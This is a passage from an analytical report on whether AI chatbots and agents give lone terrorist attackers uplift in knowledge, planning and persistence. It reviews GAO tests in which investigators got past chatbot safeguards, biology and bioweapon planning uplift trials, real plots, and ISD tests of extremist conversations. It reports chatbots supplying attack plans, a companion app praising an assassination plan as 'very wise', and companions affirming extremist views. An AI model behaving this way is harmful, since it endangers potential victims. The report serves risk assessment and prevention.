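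### What a persistent user can get

The CT-AI pilot ended each exchange at the first answer, but investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, continued past it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. In less than 12 hours, each provided information that someone could use to plan and carry out an attack, including a target, a time and a method.

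In every case, the safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them with techniques that GAO calls common. This is the most relevant finding for assessing lone actors, because it suggests that refusals mostly delay persistent users rather than stop them.

The sample is tiny, though. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the researchers ran the experiment once per platform, randomly assigning each to either an explosive attack or an attack on the electricity grid. Four successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate of only about one half. The companies also told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests.

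GAO concluded that the plans were viable after research, surveillance and interviews with experts. ABC News reports that these experts included the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. Such checks can catch factual errors, but they can't establish that a novice could do what the plan requires. The next section covers whether plans of this sort are sound.

GAO says that the information "wasn't new", but that the platforms assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. All four runs used AI, however, so they don't measure how long the same investigators would have needed without it. GAO also notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Professional investigators presumably know what a workable plan has to contain, and so when to reject an answer and ask again, but a novice may not.

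### Novices with and without AI models

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference AI models make to novices. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, all doable on a computer ("in silico"). Ten participants, mostly from fields such as English, psychology and film, worked through six sets of written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks without. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did a single coding task, either with models or without. The time limit was an hour and a half for many of the questions and 13 hours for the longest task.

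People working without AI could search the internet freely but had to avoid AI summaries in the search results. People working with AI had access to several leading models from mid-2025 and could question them throughout the task or check one model's answer against another's. This is much closer to how a motivated person would use AI than asking a single question.

With the models, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. The paper's headline figure is that they were 4.16 times more accurate, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87, but this is a ratio of odds. If p is the probability of a correct answer, then

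odds = p / (1 − p).

A probability of 5 per cent gives odds of about 0.053. Multiplying these odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, or a probability of about 18 per cent. The uplift U, defined in the first section as accuracy with AI divided by accuracy without it, was therefore about three and a half.

That is a large effect, and it appeared on seven of the eight task sets. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, the average score was 27.7 per cent with models and 5.1 per cent without. On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, the scores were 41.3 and 10.4 per cent. Yet the overall figure also means that novices with AI still got more than four answers in five wrong. (Several of the tests were strict, and gave credit only for picking out every correct statement in a list. On a gentler measure that allowed for partly correct answers, the novices with models were again ahead.)

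Zhang and colleagues could compare the novices with experts on four task sets, and the novices with models did better on three of them. They scored 27.7 per cent in virology against the experts' 22.2, and 41.3 on human pathogens against 31.0. The experts still did better in molecular biology, with 32.5 per cent against 25.3. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. So the results don't show that a novice with a model can match an expert who has the same amount of time. But the extra time alone can't explain the novices' higher scores, because novices without AI had it too and scored far below the experts in virology and on human pathogens.

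The study has other weaknesses. All the results on the six written sets come from only ten people, though the sets contain many questions. Some participants had experience testing or prompting language models, which probably made them better at using one than most novices would be. Everyone also knew which condition they were in, which may have affected how hard they tried.

### When the person makes the answer worse

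Novices using AI models often scored lower than the models did alone, and many would have done better by copying a good model's answer. In molecular biology, the models alone scored 49.2 per cent, while novices using models scored 25.3 per cent. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the models alone scored 60.5 per cent and the novices 42.2 per cent.

This did not happen on every test. On human pathogens, the novices with AI and the average model scored about the same. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the novices with AI scored 27.8 per cent and the best model alone scored 21.1 per cent. That result is doubtful because a few participants found some of the questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that set early.

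The losses probably occurred because the novices couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. About 83 per cent of those with AI tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when models gave conflicting answers. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score better. Checking an answer is normally good practice, but a person who doesn't know the subject may well check a correct answer and reject it.

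A compliance test can overstate what would-be attackers gain, because it grades the model's answer before a confused person can misapply it. But an uplift trial with inexperienced users can understate what they might gain later, as people learn how far to trust the models and as the models improve. If the novice's own judgement lowers the score, handing the whole task to an AI agent might raise it, at least for tasks that involve only reading, reasoning and writing.

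Safeguards seem to have done little in this study, as 89.6 per cent of participants with AI mentioned no difficulty getting past them. The figure comes from what people wrote about their tasks, so it includes anyone who ran into a refusal and didn't mention it. The tasks were also biology questions from existing tests, which look more like a student's work than an attack plan, so the figure does not show how often terrorists would succeed.

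### If the information was already public

A sceptic can accept all these results and still doubt that they matter, because the information in GAO's test was already public and the manuals that past lone attackers downloaded rarely led to deadly bombings. On this view, AI models provide better-written versions of information that was easy to get without them.

The unaided group in the biology trial is the best answer to this objection. They had the internet and plenty of time, but their accuracy was about 5 per cent. The information they needed may well have been public, in that a specialist could have found it, but it was of almost no use to them. On a hard subject, selecting the relevant information, explaining it and correcting the reader's mistakes are therefore forms of help, and possibly most of the help a novice needs.

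It is less clear which of the three matters most. The one task set on which AI models made no clear difference was a long virology design problem, where novices scored 58.2 per cent without AI and 53.4 per cent with it, a gap small enough to be chance. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper at the start, and they suspect that participants therefore didn't have to search for the right source, only read it. If so, selecting the right source accounts for a good part of the models' value elsewhere. But only about 15 people did the task, and its instructions accidentally left out a required section.

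Other evidence from the same study suggests that AI helped people by correcting their errors. Zhang and colleagues used language models to label participants' responses, without telling the models who had used AI. Corrections of major errors were about 37 percentage points more common in responses from people with AI, with a plausible range of 6 to 67 points. But participants named error detection as the most useful kind of help in only 12 per cent of their ratings, compared with 35 per cent for explanations of concepts. People may be bad at noticing which kind of help improved their answers.

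Hadley also replies to the sceptic that a person radicalising alone may gain a little at a time from a model that corrects a misunderstanding, removes a hesitation or treats the project as serious. He argues that the objection overlooks this because it assumes a single decisive disclosure. His pilot can't test the idea because it used only single questions. The biology trial gives some support to the claim that knowledge can build up gradually. On most task sets, the scores of people with AI kept improving as they worked, while the scores of people without it hardly moved.

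A person who has a correct answer may still fail when they try to use it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models may be lowering the barriers of specialised expertise and tacit knowledge. Their results support the claim about expertise, as far as written questions can measure it. Testing the claim about tacit knowledge would require trials in real laboratories, since nobody in this study handled any materials. The results also do not apply to simple attacks with a knife or a gun, for which most lone attackers already knew enough.

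Participants with AI also reported more confidence at every stage than those without it. When they said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time. Participants without AI were right about 35 per cent of the time when they felt certain, but they felt certain less often. Because believing that an attack is feasible helps to sustain intent, this extra confidence could lead more people to attempt difficult projects, including many who would then fail.

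## Planning: scored plans and known plots

A person can know everything a project requires and still have no workable plan. Planning also involves choosing among options, putting steps in order, foreseeing problems, and matching aims to means. Someone who wants to open a café may have read widely about leases, licences, equipment and staff, but they still have to choose a site, apply for the licence before hiring anyone, leave room for a late delivery, and decide whether their savings will pay for a kitchen or only for a coffee machine.

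An AI model can help with all four, since they mostly involve reading, reasoning and writing. Its help is probably least reliable on the last, deciding how ambitious the plan should be, because that depends on the planner's money, skill, time and nerve. A chatbot has only the user's description of these, which may be wrong.

Lone attackers mostly fit their ambitions to their abilities, as Ackerman and Pinson observed for unconventional weapons. Planning advice could raise or lower those ambitions. Someone might come to believe that a difficult attack is within reach, attempt it and fail. Or they might drop a difficult idea for a simpler one and succeed, in which case the AI would have made an attack more dangerous without teaching the attacker any new skill. The main trials of AI-assisted planning can't detect either effect, because the researchers set the goal and participants only work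 out how to reach it.

### Plans that experts scored

In these uplift trials, participants play an attacker and experts grade their written plans. The best-known trials concern biological weapons, which could do the most harm, so these trials are a poor guide to the simpler attacks that lone actors usually attempt.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest ran an early planning study at RAND, an American research organisation, and published it in 2024 as *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Twelve teams of three people, a mix of experts, students and novices, had seven weeks to plan an attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams and those with the other slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The novices' plans had major flaws that made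 success extremely unlikely.

This was a weak test of whether AI helps. Twelve teams were split across three conditions, about four in each, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The participants also used public versions of the models, which often refused to answer, so the result reflects the safeguards of 2023 as much as the models' ability to plan.

OpenAI removed the second problem in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) by using a research version of GPT-4 that refused less. Fifty biologists with doctorates and fifty students completed written tasks, with or without the model, and graders marked their answers out of ten. Experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. These differences were too small to rule out chance. The experts' gain was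 larger, perhaps because they knew what to ask, although one might expect a tool that replaces expertise to help students more.

The results became stronger in 2025. In March, Anthropic reported in *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* that novices wrote somewhat better plans with its model than without it, but that even the best plan had critical mistakes that would have made it fail. In a trial for the Claude Opus 4 system card, which Anthropic published with the model in May, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25 per cent, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed averaged 63 per cent.

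In a 2026 trial for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic had 33 biologists with PhD-level training write plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. On a scale from 0 to 1, those with the model scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, a difference too large to put down to chance. The graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

These trials differed in their participants, tasks, marking schemes and safeguards, so their scores can't be read as a trend from no effect in 2024 to a large one in 2026. It is safer to conclude that, by 2026, a leading model substantially improved written plans even for people who already knew the subject. Models have improved since that trial, so a biologist using the best one now could probably score higher than 0.64.

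Lone attackers with doctorates in biology are very rare, but the FBI concluded that a single scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Such attackers already have most of the ability that others lack, so a modest improvement might be enough for them.

### How one error can defeat a plan

A score of 0.64 means much less for a plan than for an exam, because a plan can get most things right and still fail on a single point. For example, a café owner who chooses the perfect site, menu and staff still can't open without a licence.

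Suppose a project has n steps, all of them necessary, and the planner gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the whole plan is right is then

P = pⁿ.

With ten steps and p = 0.37, the chance of a correct plan, P, is about 0.00005, or one in 20,000. With p = 0.64, it is about 0.012, or one in 87, which is more than 200 times higher but still low. If p rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the average score goes up by only nine points, but P goes from 0.35 to 0.90. On this model, an improvement near the top of the scale matters much more than an equally large one lower down, so a small gain in a future trial could be more worrying than the large gain in 2026.

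The formula oversimplifies real plans. Marking schemes give credit for points that hardly matter. Mistakes also tend to cluster, because someone who misunderstands one step will often get related steps wrong too, and this would make flawless plans more common than the formula implies for the same average score. The formula also treats every error as final, although a planner may notice a mistake and correct it, perhaps with the help of the same AI model.

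Ratios are misleading here too, because a plan can't score above 1. People without AI scored 0.37, so even perfect plans from everyone with AI would have given an uplift of only 1/0.37, or 2.7. The actual uplift was 0.64/0.37, about 1.7. That looks small beside the fourfold or fivefold effects that people often treat as alarming, but no result in this trial could have been that large.

For these reasons, the graders' verdict that no plan was fully viable is more useful than the average score, but it too rests on a small number of people. Only some of the 33 biologists used the model. Even if all of them had, a count of zero would be compatible with a true rate of viable plans as high as 9 per cent, which would be a high rate for a weapon that might kill thousands.

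Graders can also be wrong, and nobody can check their judgments by trying the plans out. They may reject a plan for a flaw that its author would soon have noticed, or accept one whose flaw would appear only in practice.

In the covert test of four chatbots, GAO judged all the attack plans viable. This does not contradict the earlier result, because an attacker using explosives or targeting the electricity grid may have fewer chances to make a ruinous mistake than one using a biological weapon.

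Most of the lone actors in Schuurman and colleagues' sample did at least some planning before chatbots existed, so coherent plans for simple attacks were never especially scarce. GAO's result shows that chatbots can supply such a plan quickly, but not that many lone attackers had failed because they lacked one.

### Plots in which people used chatbots

Real plots avoid the artificiality of the trials, because the plotters chose their own aims and had to act on their own plans. Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova analyse twelve such plots in *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026 by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research centre in The Hague. They looked for violent plots in Europe and North America in which AI chatbots supported the plotters. Because they wanted to know whether AI helps people prepare attacks, they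 left out its much more common use in making or spreading propaganda. They then compared the cases with experts' predictions about malicious uses of AI.

The analysis also reports that ICCT has identified at least eleven plots involving generative AI since the beginning of 2025, so presumably one of the twelve is older. That is about one every two months across two continents. For 2025, Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026), the European Union's annual report on terrorism, lists 45 terrorist attacks in ten member states and 486 arrests for terrorism-related offences in 21. The two sources cover different regions and count different things, so their figures can't be used to calculate a proportion, but plots with known AI use appear to be a small minority.

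The true number is almost certainly higher, because a plot enters such a dataset only if the authorities discover it, find evidence of AI use and make that evidence public. Sometimes they disclose very little. In ICCT's opening example, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack with an extremist motive. They alleged that he had used AI in the "potential planning of an attack", but kept the details of the case confidential. That allegation could refer to anything from a single question to months of detailed advice.

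In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) report a notable rise that year in cases where extremists used AI to plan, research or prepare attacks. In their database of plots and attacks, people used AI for three purposes: to learn about subjects ranging from weapons to avoiding discovery, to produce images of the attack they had in mind, and to refine their tactics in conversation with it.

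Only the last of these is planning in the full sense. Learning supplies information, and making a picture of an attack adds no obvious practical ability, though it may help someone rehearse or stay committed. In other cases, AI seems to have provided company more than advice. Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, had talked to a companion chatbot about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II.

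A rise in the number of plots involving a chatbot is weak evidence that AI makes attacks easier. ChatGPT reached 100 million users faster than any earlier consumer application, as Broekaert and Webber point out, and people who plan violence use popular products like everyone else. Suppose there are 100 plots a year, and the share of people who routinely ask a chatbot questions grows from 10 to 50 per cent. If plotters are like other people in this respect, the number of plots involving a chatbot will rise from 10 to 50, even if the total number of plots and their chances of success stay the same.

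To find a real effect, researchers would need to compare plotters who used AI with similar plotters who didn't, and see who got further. Twelve cases are too few for that. The comparison would also be biased, because chatbot records may help police stop a plot or prove it in court, so plots involving AI may be more likely to fail and to become known. The closest available answer is still that Kempkey and colleagues found little evidence that AI helped plotters much in 2025.

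### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025 a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas. According to *Overlooking the obvious*, a Breaking Defense opinion article by Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, law enforcement called it the first known incident in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device. It is very hard to say what the AI contributed, though the case has since become a standard example of AI-assisted terrorism.

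The driver, Matthew Livelsberger, was a serving soldier in the US Army's special forces. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven other people. Police published some of the questions he had asked ChatGPT. OpenAI said that the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity.

Measuring the uplift would require knowing how Livelsberger would have done without ChatGPT. Trials include an unaided group for this comparison, which a real case lacks. A record of Livelsberger's questions doesn't show what he already knew. Someone with long military experience may type the same question to learn something, to check something he half remembers, or because asking a chatbot is easier than looking it up.

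It is also hard to judge from the outcome how much his training or ChatGPT's advice helped. Nobody else died, but Livelsberger may never have intended to kill many people. In notes that police recovered, he called the explosion a "wake-up call" and denied that it was a terrorist attack. Without knowing his aim, we can't say how far he fell short of it, let alone how much further short he would have fallen without ChatGPT.

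A case from India has a similar difficulty. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a charge sheet that Indian investigators filed over a bombing in Delhi in November 2025. The investigators reportedly wrote that the main accused used both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a weapon. ChatGPT was decisive only if he could not have learned enough from YouTube alone. The accused was also linked to al-Qaeda in the Indian Subcontinent, so he may have had human help and is at best a doubtful example of a lone actor.

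Court documents will probably keep mentioning AI more often than they clarify its role. A written conversation about an attack is excellent evidence of intent, so prosecutors have good reason to cite it whether or not the advice was useful. They need to prove what the accused planned and did, but seldom what he could have done with only a search engine.

### Efficiency and ability

Some terrorism scholars accept that extremists use AI but doubt that it gives them much new capability. One version of their argument draws on the psychologist James J. Gibson's term "affordance", which he coined for what an environment allows an animal to do. A tree offers food to one animal and an escape route to another. What a tool lets someone do also depends on both the tool and the user, and the user can be mistaken about it. A detailed plan from a chatbot is a false affordance for someone who has no means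 of carrying it out, though it may look very useful to them.

On this view, a tool changes terrorism only if it does something attackers need, is easy to get, and has the effect they want. Chatbots are easy to get and make research faster. But people could already study a target from home with maps, photographs and search engines, so the sceptics count this as a gain in efficiency, not a new ability. The more frightening possibilities, such as wholly new methods of attack, remain mostly hypothetical. Terrorists have generally preferred tools that are cheap, simple and reliable. Many attackers turned to knives and vehicles in the years when politicians were warning of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction.

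The CSIS brief similarly predicts that AI's help with operational planning will be "evolutionary rather than transformational", because much of the information is already online and AI mainly organises it faster and fits it to the user. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade, so most attackers have had little need for anything more sophisticated. The brief expects less able attackers to become modestly more competent, and adds that small improvements still matter where lone actors are already a serious threat.

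Brobst takes the opposing view. He agrees that AI developers should worry about weapons of mass destruction, but thinks that conventional attacks are the likelier danger and that developers neglect them. In his Breaking Defense article, he argues that attacks often fail because of technical incompetence and poor logistics, which better access to information can overcome. As evidence of growing use of AI, he cites the Islamic State's guidance to its supporters on AI tools, the Las Vegas explosion, and the allegation that the attacker in a Canadian school shooting in February 2026 had consulted ChatGPT beforehand. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) likewise argues that terrorist groups recognised the value of these systems long before governments saw the danger. Her evidence comes from interviews with former members of Boko Haram, an armed group whose members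 can train and correct one another, so her findings may not apply to people acting alone.

In an article for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Broekaert and Clarke summarise the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists typically adopt technologies that are accessible, fairly cheap, easy to carry and conceal, simple to use, and on general sale. A chatbot on a phone has nearly all of these properties. Sceptics cite this preference for simple tools as a reason for calm, but it is also a reason to expect attackers to take up chatbots quickly. The two sides' remaining disagreement is over whether this makes attacks any worse.

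Brobst and CSIS also agree that incompetence causes many failures. CSIS lists stress, inexperience, poor tradecraft and logistical incompetence, and concludes that AI can't eliminate these constraints. Both positions seem partly right, because AI can help with some of these causes more than others. Logistics is largely planning, so an AI model can help someone order tasks and notice what they have forgotten, but a written plan doesn't remove stress on the day. How much AI helps therefore depends on how often attacks fail for each reason, which the studies of past lone attackers don't record.

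Brobst tries to show how large the danger is by comparing pairs of attacks. The Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, while the 2013 attack on the Boston Marathon, in his count, killed five. He attributes the difference largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can assist with. But the Oklahoma City bombers also had military training, as he notes, and McVeigh had Nichols's help. As in the Las Vegas case, the advantages came together, so nobody can isolate how much information contributed. His second pair compares the 2015 shooting in San Bernardino, which killed 14, with the Islamic State's attacks in Paris the same year, which killed 130. A married couple carried out the first and several coordinated teams backed by an organisation carried out the second, a difference in manpower that better planning would not have removed.

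The known cases fit the sceptical view better so far. Plotters have mostly used AI for things that earlier plotters did by other means, and no public case clearly shows someone succeeding at an attack that would have been beyond them without it. But we would expect the same pattern if AI had a real but moderate effect, because there are few cases and the authorities disclose little about each. Many of the cases also involve models from 2025 or earlier, which were much weaker than current ones.

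The sceptics' distinction between efficiency and ability also has a weakness, because a gain in efficiency is a gain in ability for anyone who would otherwise have run out of patience. If a project takes 60 hours of research by ordinary means and 10 hours with a chatbot, the chatbot only saves a patient person time, but it allows someone who would quit after 20 hours to finish the research. The time savings that GAO described would matter most for such people, but nobody knows how many of them there are, because records of known plots leave out those who give up early.

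### Chatbots so far, and few if any agents

All this evidence about real plots concerns chatbots. ICCT describes its twelve plots as supported by chatbots. The Las Vegas and Delhi cases and the Canadian school shooting involved versions of ChatGPT, and Chail used a companion chatbot. Police have not said what the Montreal teenager allegedly used. No public account of these cases describes an AI agent working through a plan or acting on the attacker's behalf.

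The Las Vegas case is the clearest, because OpenAI released its first agent for consumers only later that month. ChatGPT can now act as an agent as well as answer questions, so a police statement that a suspect "used ChatGPT" in 2026 could refer to either. Some of the cases counted as chatbot use may therefore already involve agents.

Researchers at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, examined whether malicious users employ agents to generate ideas, plan attacks or execute them. In *Next-Generation Terrorism* (d'Amato, Boira-Lopez and colleagues, 2026), they conclude that the rate of such use is currently low. They define agents broadly, including simple reflex systems, which respond to inputs by a fixed rule as a thermostat does, as well as systems that pursue goals or learn. A narrower definition, limited to the AI agents that matter here, could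 only reduce the number of cases.

They still forecast more use, because terrorists have adopted other technologies once those became common. The 2025 version of *Next-Generation Terrorism* described its forecast cases as hypothetical. RSIS similarly treats agents as the next major challenge in extremist recruitment, not an established one. August Pfluger, a Republican congressman, went further in a letter asking GAO to examine the subject, writing that generative and agentic AI "could fundamentally alter the global terrorism landscape" (Pfluger 2026). For agents, this is a prediction that may prove true. The record of plots neither supports nor refutes it, because we would expect little use in a technology's first years whether or not attackers later adopted it.

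The move from chatbots to agents may change planning itself fairly little, because a chatbot can already write, criticise and rewrite a plan. An agent can also check the plan against current conditions and revise it when they change. If the café owner's preferred site is no longer available, an agent can find that out, look for another and rework the budget before the owner notices. Chatbots that search the web can do some of this when asked. An agent would have a larger advantage after the plan is written, when somebody has to keep working through it for weeks.

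## Persistence: keeping a long project going

Carrying out a plan over weeks takes both resolve and the ability to work through setbacks. Someone restoring a boat alone may lose heart halfway through the winter, and encouragement might help them continue. Or they may stay keen but never get the engine running because they can't work out which of their repairs went wrong, in which case they need a mechanic.

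AI systems might supply both the resolve and the labor a long project needs, though probably not the same systems. A chatbot can encourage someone, and an agent can do part of the work. Researchers have measured agents' ability to finish long tasks many times, but the evidence on how chatbots affect resolve consists mainly of a few real cases and some tests in which researchers played the user.

### How resolve runs out

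Isolation, doubt and frustration probably end many violent projects, though there seems to be no study of abandoned plots to confirm this. A person alone lacks the emotional support that Collins describes in small groups. They may doubt whether the act is right or whether it will work. Frustration adds to the practical doubt, because each setback takes effort and makes success look less likely. Volunteers in the laboratory trial in the next section also became frustrated or dropped out, even though they had no violent act ahead of them. The attackers in the published studies mostly overcame these problems, since their preparations had often begun months or years earlier.

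Isolation can also protect a plot, because a person who confides in nobody has nobody to talk them out of it. An AI companion, a chatbot designed for intimate, personal conversation, might relieve the loneliness without bringing in anyone who objects. Many chatbots are also sycophantic, meaning they tend to say what pleases the user, so a companion may not object to a plan to hurt someone that would usually appall a friend.

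### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas Day 2021 Chail, who was 19, entered the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023), delivered after six days of psychiatric evidence, is the fullest account.

Chail wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British-led troops killed Indian civilians. He had also come to identify with the Sith, the villains of the Star Wars films. He told a psychiatrist that he conceived the plan in early 2021. That spring he applied unsuccessfully for police and military jobs, partly to get closer to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November. He did not join Replika, a companion app, until 2 December, when he created a companion called Sarai. By then he had been planning the attack for most of a year and had owned the crossbow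 for about three weeks.

Within days Chail told the chatbot, Sarai, that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. When he wrote that he meant to kill the Queen, it replied that this was "very wise" and that it thought he could do it, according to the prosecution's case as reported by The Journal (2023), an Irish news site. The prosecutor said that the chatbot appeared to "bolster" his resolve. On 22 December he asked whether he could act earlier than planned, and it reassured him that he could. Chail expected to die and believed that he and Sarai would then be together, which he later described as quite a big motive. The chatbot therefore gave him both approval and an extra reason to continue.

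But the chatbot had also given him a reason to stop. On 11 December, when he wrote that he would probably die, it replied that it wanted to prevent this and that his purpose was to live. On Christmas morning he came out of hiding, walked towards a police officer and surrendered. Two months later he told police he had remembered those words and realised he was not a killer. Hilliard, the judge, accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan. He sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in a secure psychiatric hospital, with a further five years on licence.

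Two of the psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail had been psychotic, but both thought the chatbot might have strengthened his intentions. It probably did, but nobody can say by how much. He had kept going for months without it, and the judge found that he had the idea of killing the Queen before he became mentally ill and before he used the app. It is also hard to know whether he would have surrendered without the remark about his purpose, since we have only his own explanation.

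The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* describes Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida with no known extremist ties. His family alleges in a lawsuit that Google's Gemini chatbot drew him into a delusion over several weeks in 2025 and sent him to Miami International Airport to destroy a truck and kill any witnesses. No truck appeared, and he later took his own life. Google says the conversations were part of a lengthy role-play. If the family is right, the chatbot gave him the aim as well as the resolve, which would be a more serious failure than anything in Chail's case.

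### Longer conversations with chatbots and companions

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, tested how ten AI systems respond over longer conversations and published the results in July 2026 in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026). The systems were six mainstream general-purpose chatbots; the companions Replika, Nomi and Character.ai; and Arya, a chatbot from Gab, a fringe social network popular with the far right.

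Two analysts played users who held antisemitic, misogynistic or anti-migrant views. For each view, they simulated a curious user, a committed one, and one who wanted to act. They held 180 conversations, each starting with two fixed prompts and running to ten in total, and collected about 1,800 responses. They classified each response and scored its risk from 1 (discouraged harm) to 5 (endorsed or facilitated harm).

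About half of all responses challenged the user or tried to redirect them. Arya was by far the worst, with 162 high-risk responses out of 180, while about one in 30 responses from the mainstream systems was high-risk. Of the mainstream systems, the companion chatbots were generally more permissive. Nomi mainly affirmed what the user said, without challenging it, in 49 per cent of its responses, Replika in about 43 per cent and Character.ai in 21 per cent. The figure was between 3 and 7 per cent for ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok, but 24 per cent for Gemini.

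Risk rose during the conversations, which is the finding most relevant to persistence. The mainstream systems' average score went from 1.6 at the start to 2.1 at the end. Risk scores were about the same whether the user was merely curious or wanted to act, though one would hope for a firmer response to a user who wanted to act. Systems that went along with the user at first tended to keep doing so.

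This is moderate evidence that companions would fail to interrupt someone's resolve, and weaker evidence that they would strengthen it. A score of 2 still means low risk on ISD's scale. The analysts were also told to press harder where a system validated harmful ideas, so some of the rise may reflect their questions more than weaker safeguards. They had set up the companions to be loyal, edgy and non-judgemental, as some real users might, but this probably made agreement more likely. Ten exchanges is also a short test compared with Chail's three weeks of conversation.

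The study's main limitation is that it had no real users whose resolve could change. Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that little data links such conversations to action, but they treat Chail as a model case, in which a fantasy grew through conversation with the chatbot into a belief that the assassination was moral. The court's chronology fits this poorly, because Chail had the plan and the crossbow before those conversations began.

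### When a system discourages the user

A chatbot that someone consults every day has many chances to dissuade them, and they may tell no one else. In ISD's study, 37 per cent of all responses combined a direct challenge with detailed guidance or sources of support. Claude was the only system that consistently de-escalated conversations while recognising where they might be heading. Responses could also challenge users while being kind to them. Emotional validation, such as acknowledging that a user felt hurt, appeared in 39 per cent of the responses that mainly offered counterarguments and in only 4 per cent of those that encouraged extremism.

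No one has shown that these responses stop people. The best example of a chatbot discouraging someone is Chail's companion, which did so almost by accident, in conversations that mostly encouraged him. A user who dislikes being challenged can also switch to a more agreeable system, and ISD's results for Arya suggest that such systems are easy to find. Discouragement therefore seems most likely to work on people who are still unsure, as Chail apparently was. Dukić and colleagues suggest exploring chatbots for prevention, with independent evaluation and human supervision, and there is a decent case for trying it.

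### How agents carry a task through

An agent doesn't need encouragement to continue a long project, but it does need to keep track of its progress. Its notes have to record what it has finished, what it has tried and what remains, so that it can check each part separately and return to the last working version after a failure. People find this record-keeping tedious and skip it, but an agent can keep doing it for hours.

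The usual measure of success on long tasks is the time horizon, from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve for the chance of success, which one can write as

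p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

An agent with a 27-hour horizon typically works for less than 27 hours, because agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The horizon therefore measures difficulty more than stamina. It still captures something close to persistence, because METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a long task.

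In November 2026 METR reported that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend continued, they would reach 160 hours, a working month, in about nine months.

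The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

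The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It gives agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent. Mere skill at passing automatic tests can't easily explain this sixteenfold rise in just over a year. But the agent's work still fell short of the professional's in nearly six projects out of ten.

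### What a 50 per cent success rate implies

Suppose that a local history society wants to put its archive online. The project has five stages, each depending on the one before, and an agent has a 50 per cent chance of getting each stage right. If nobody checks the work, the chance that the whole project succeeds is

P = 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03.

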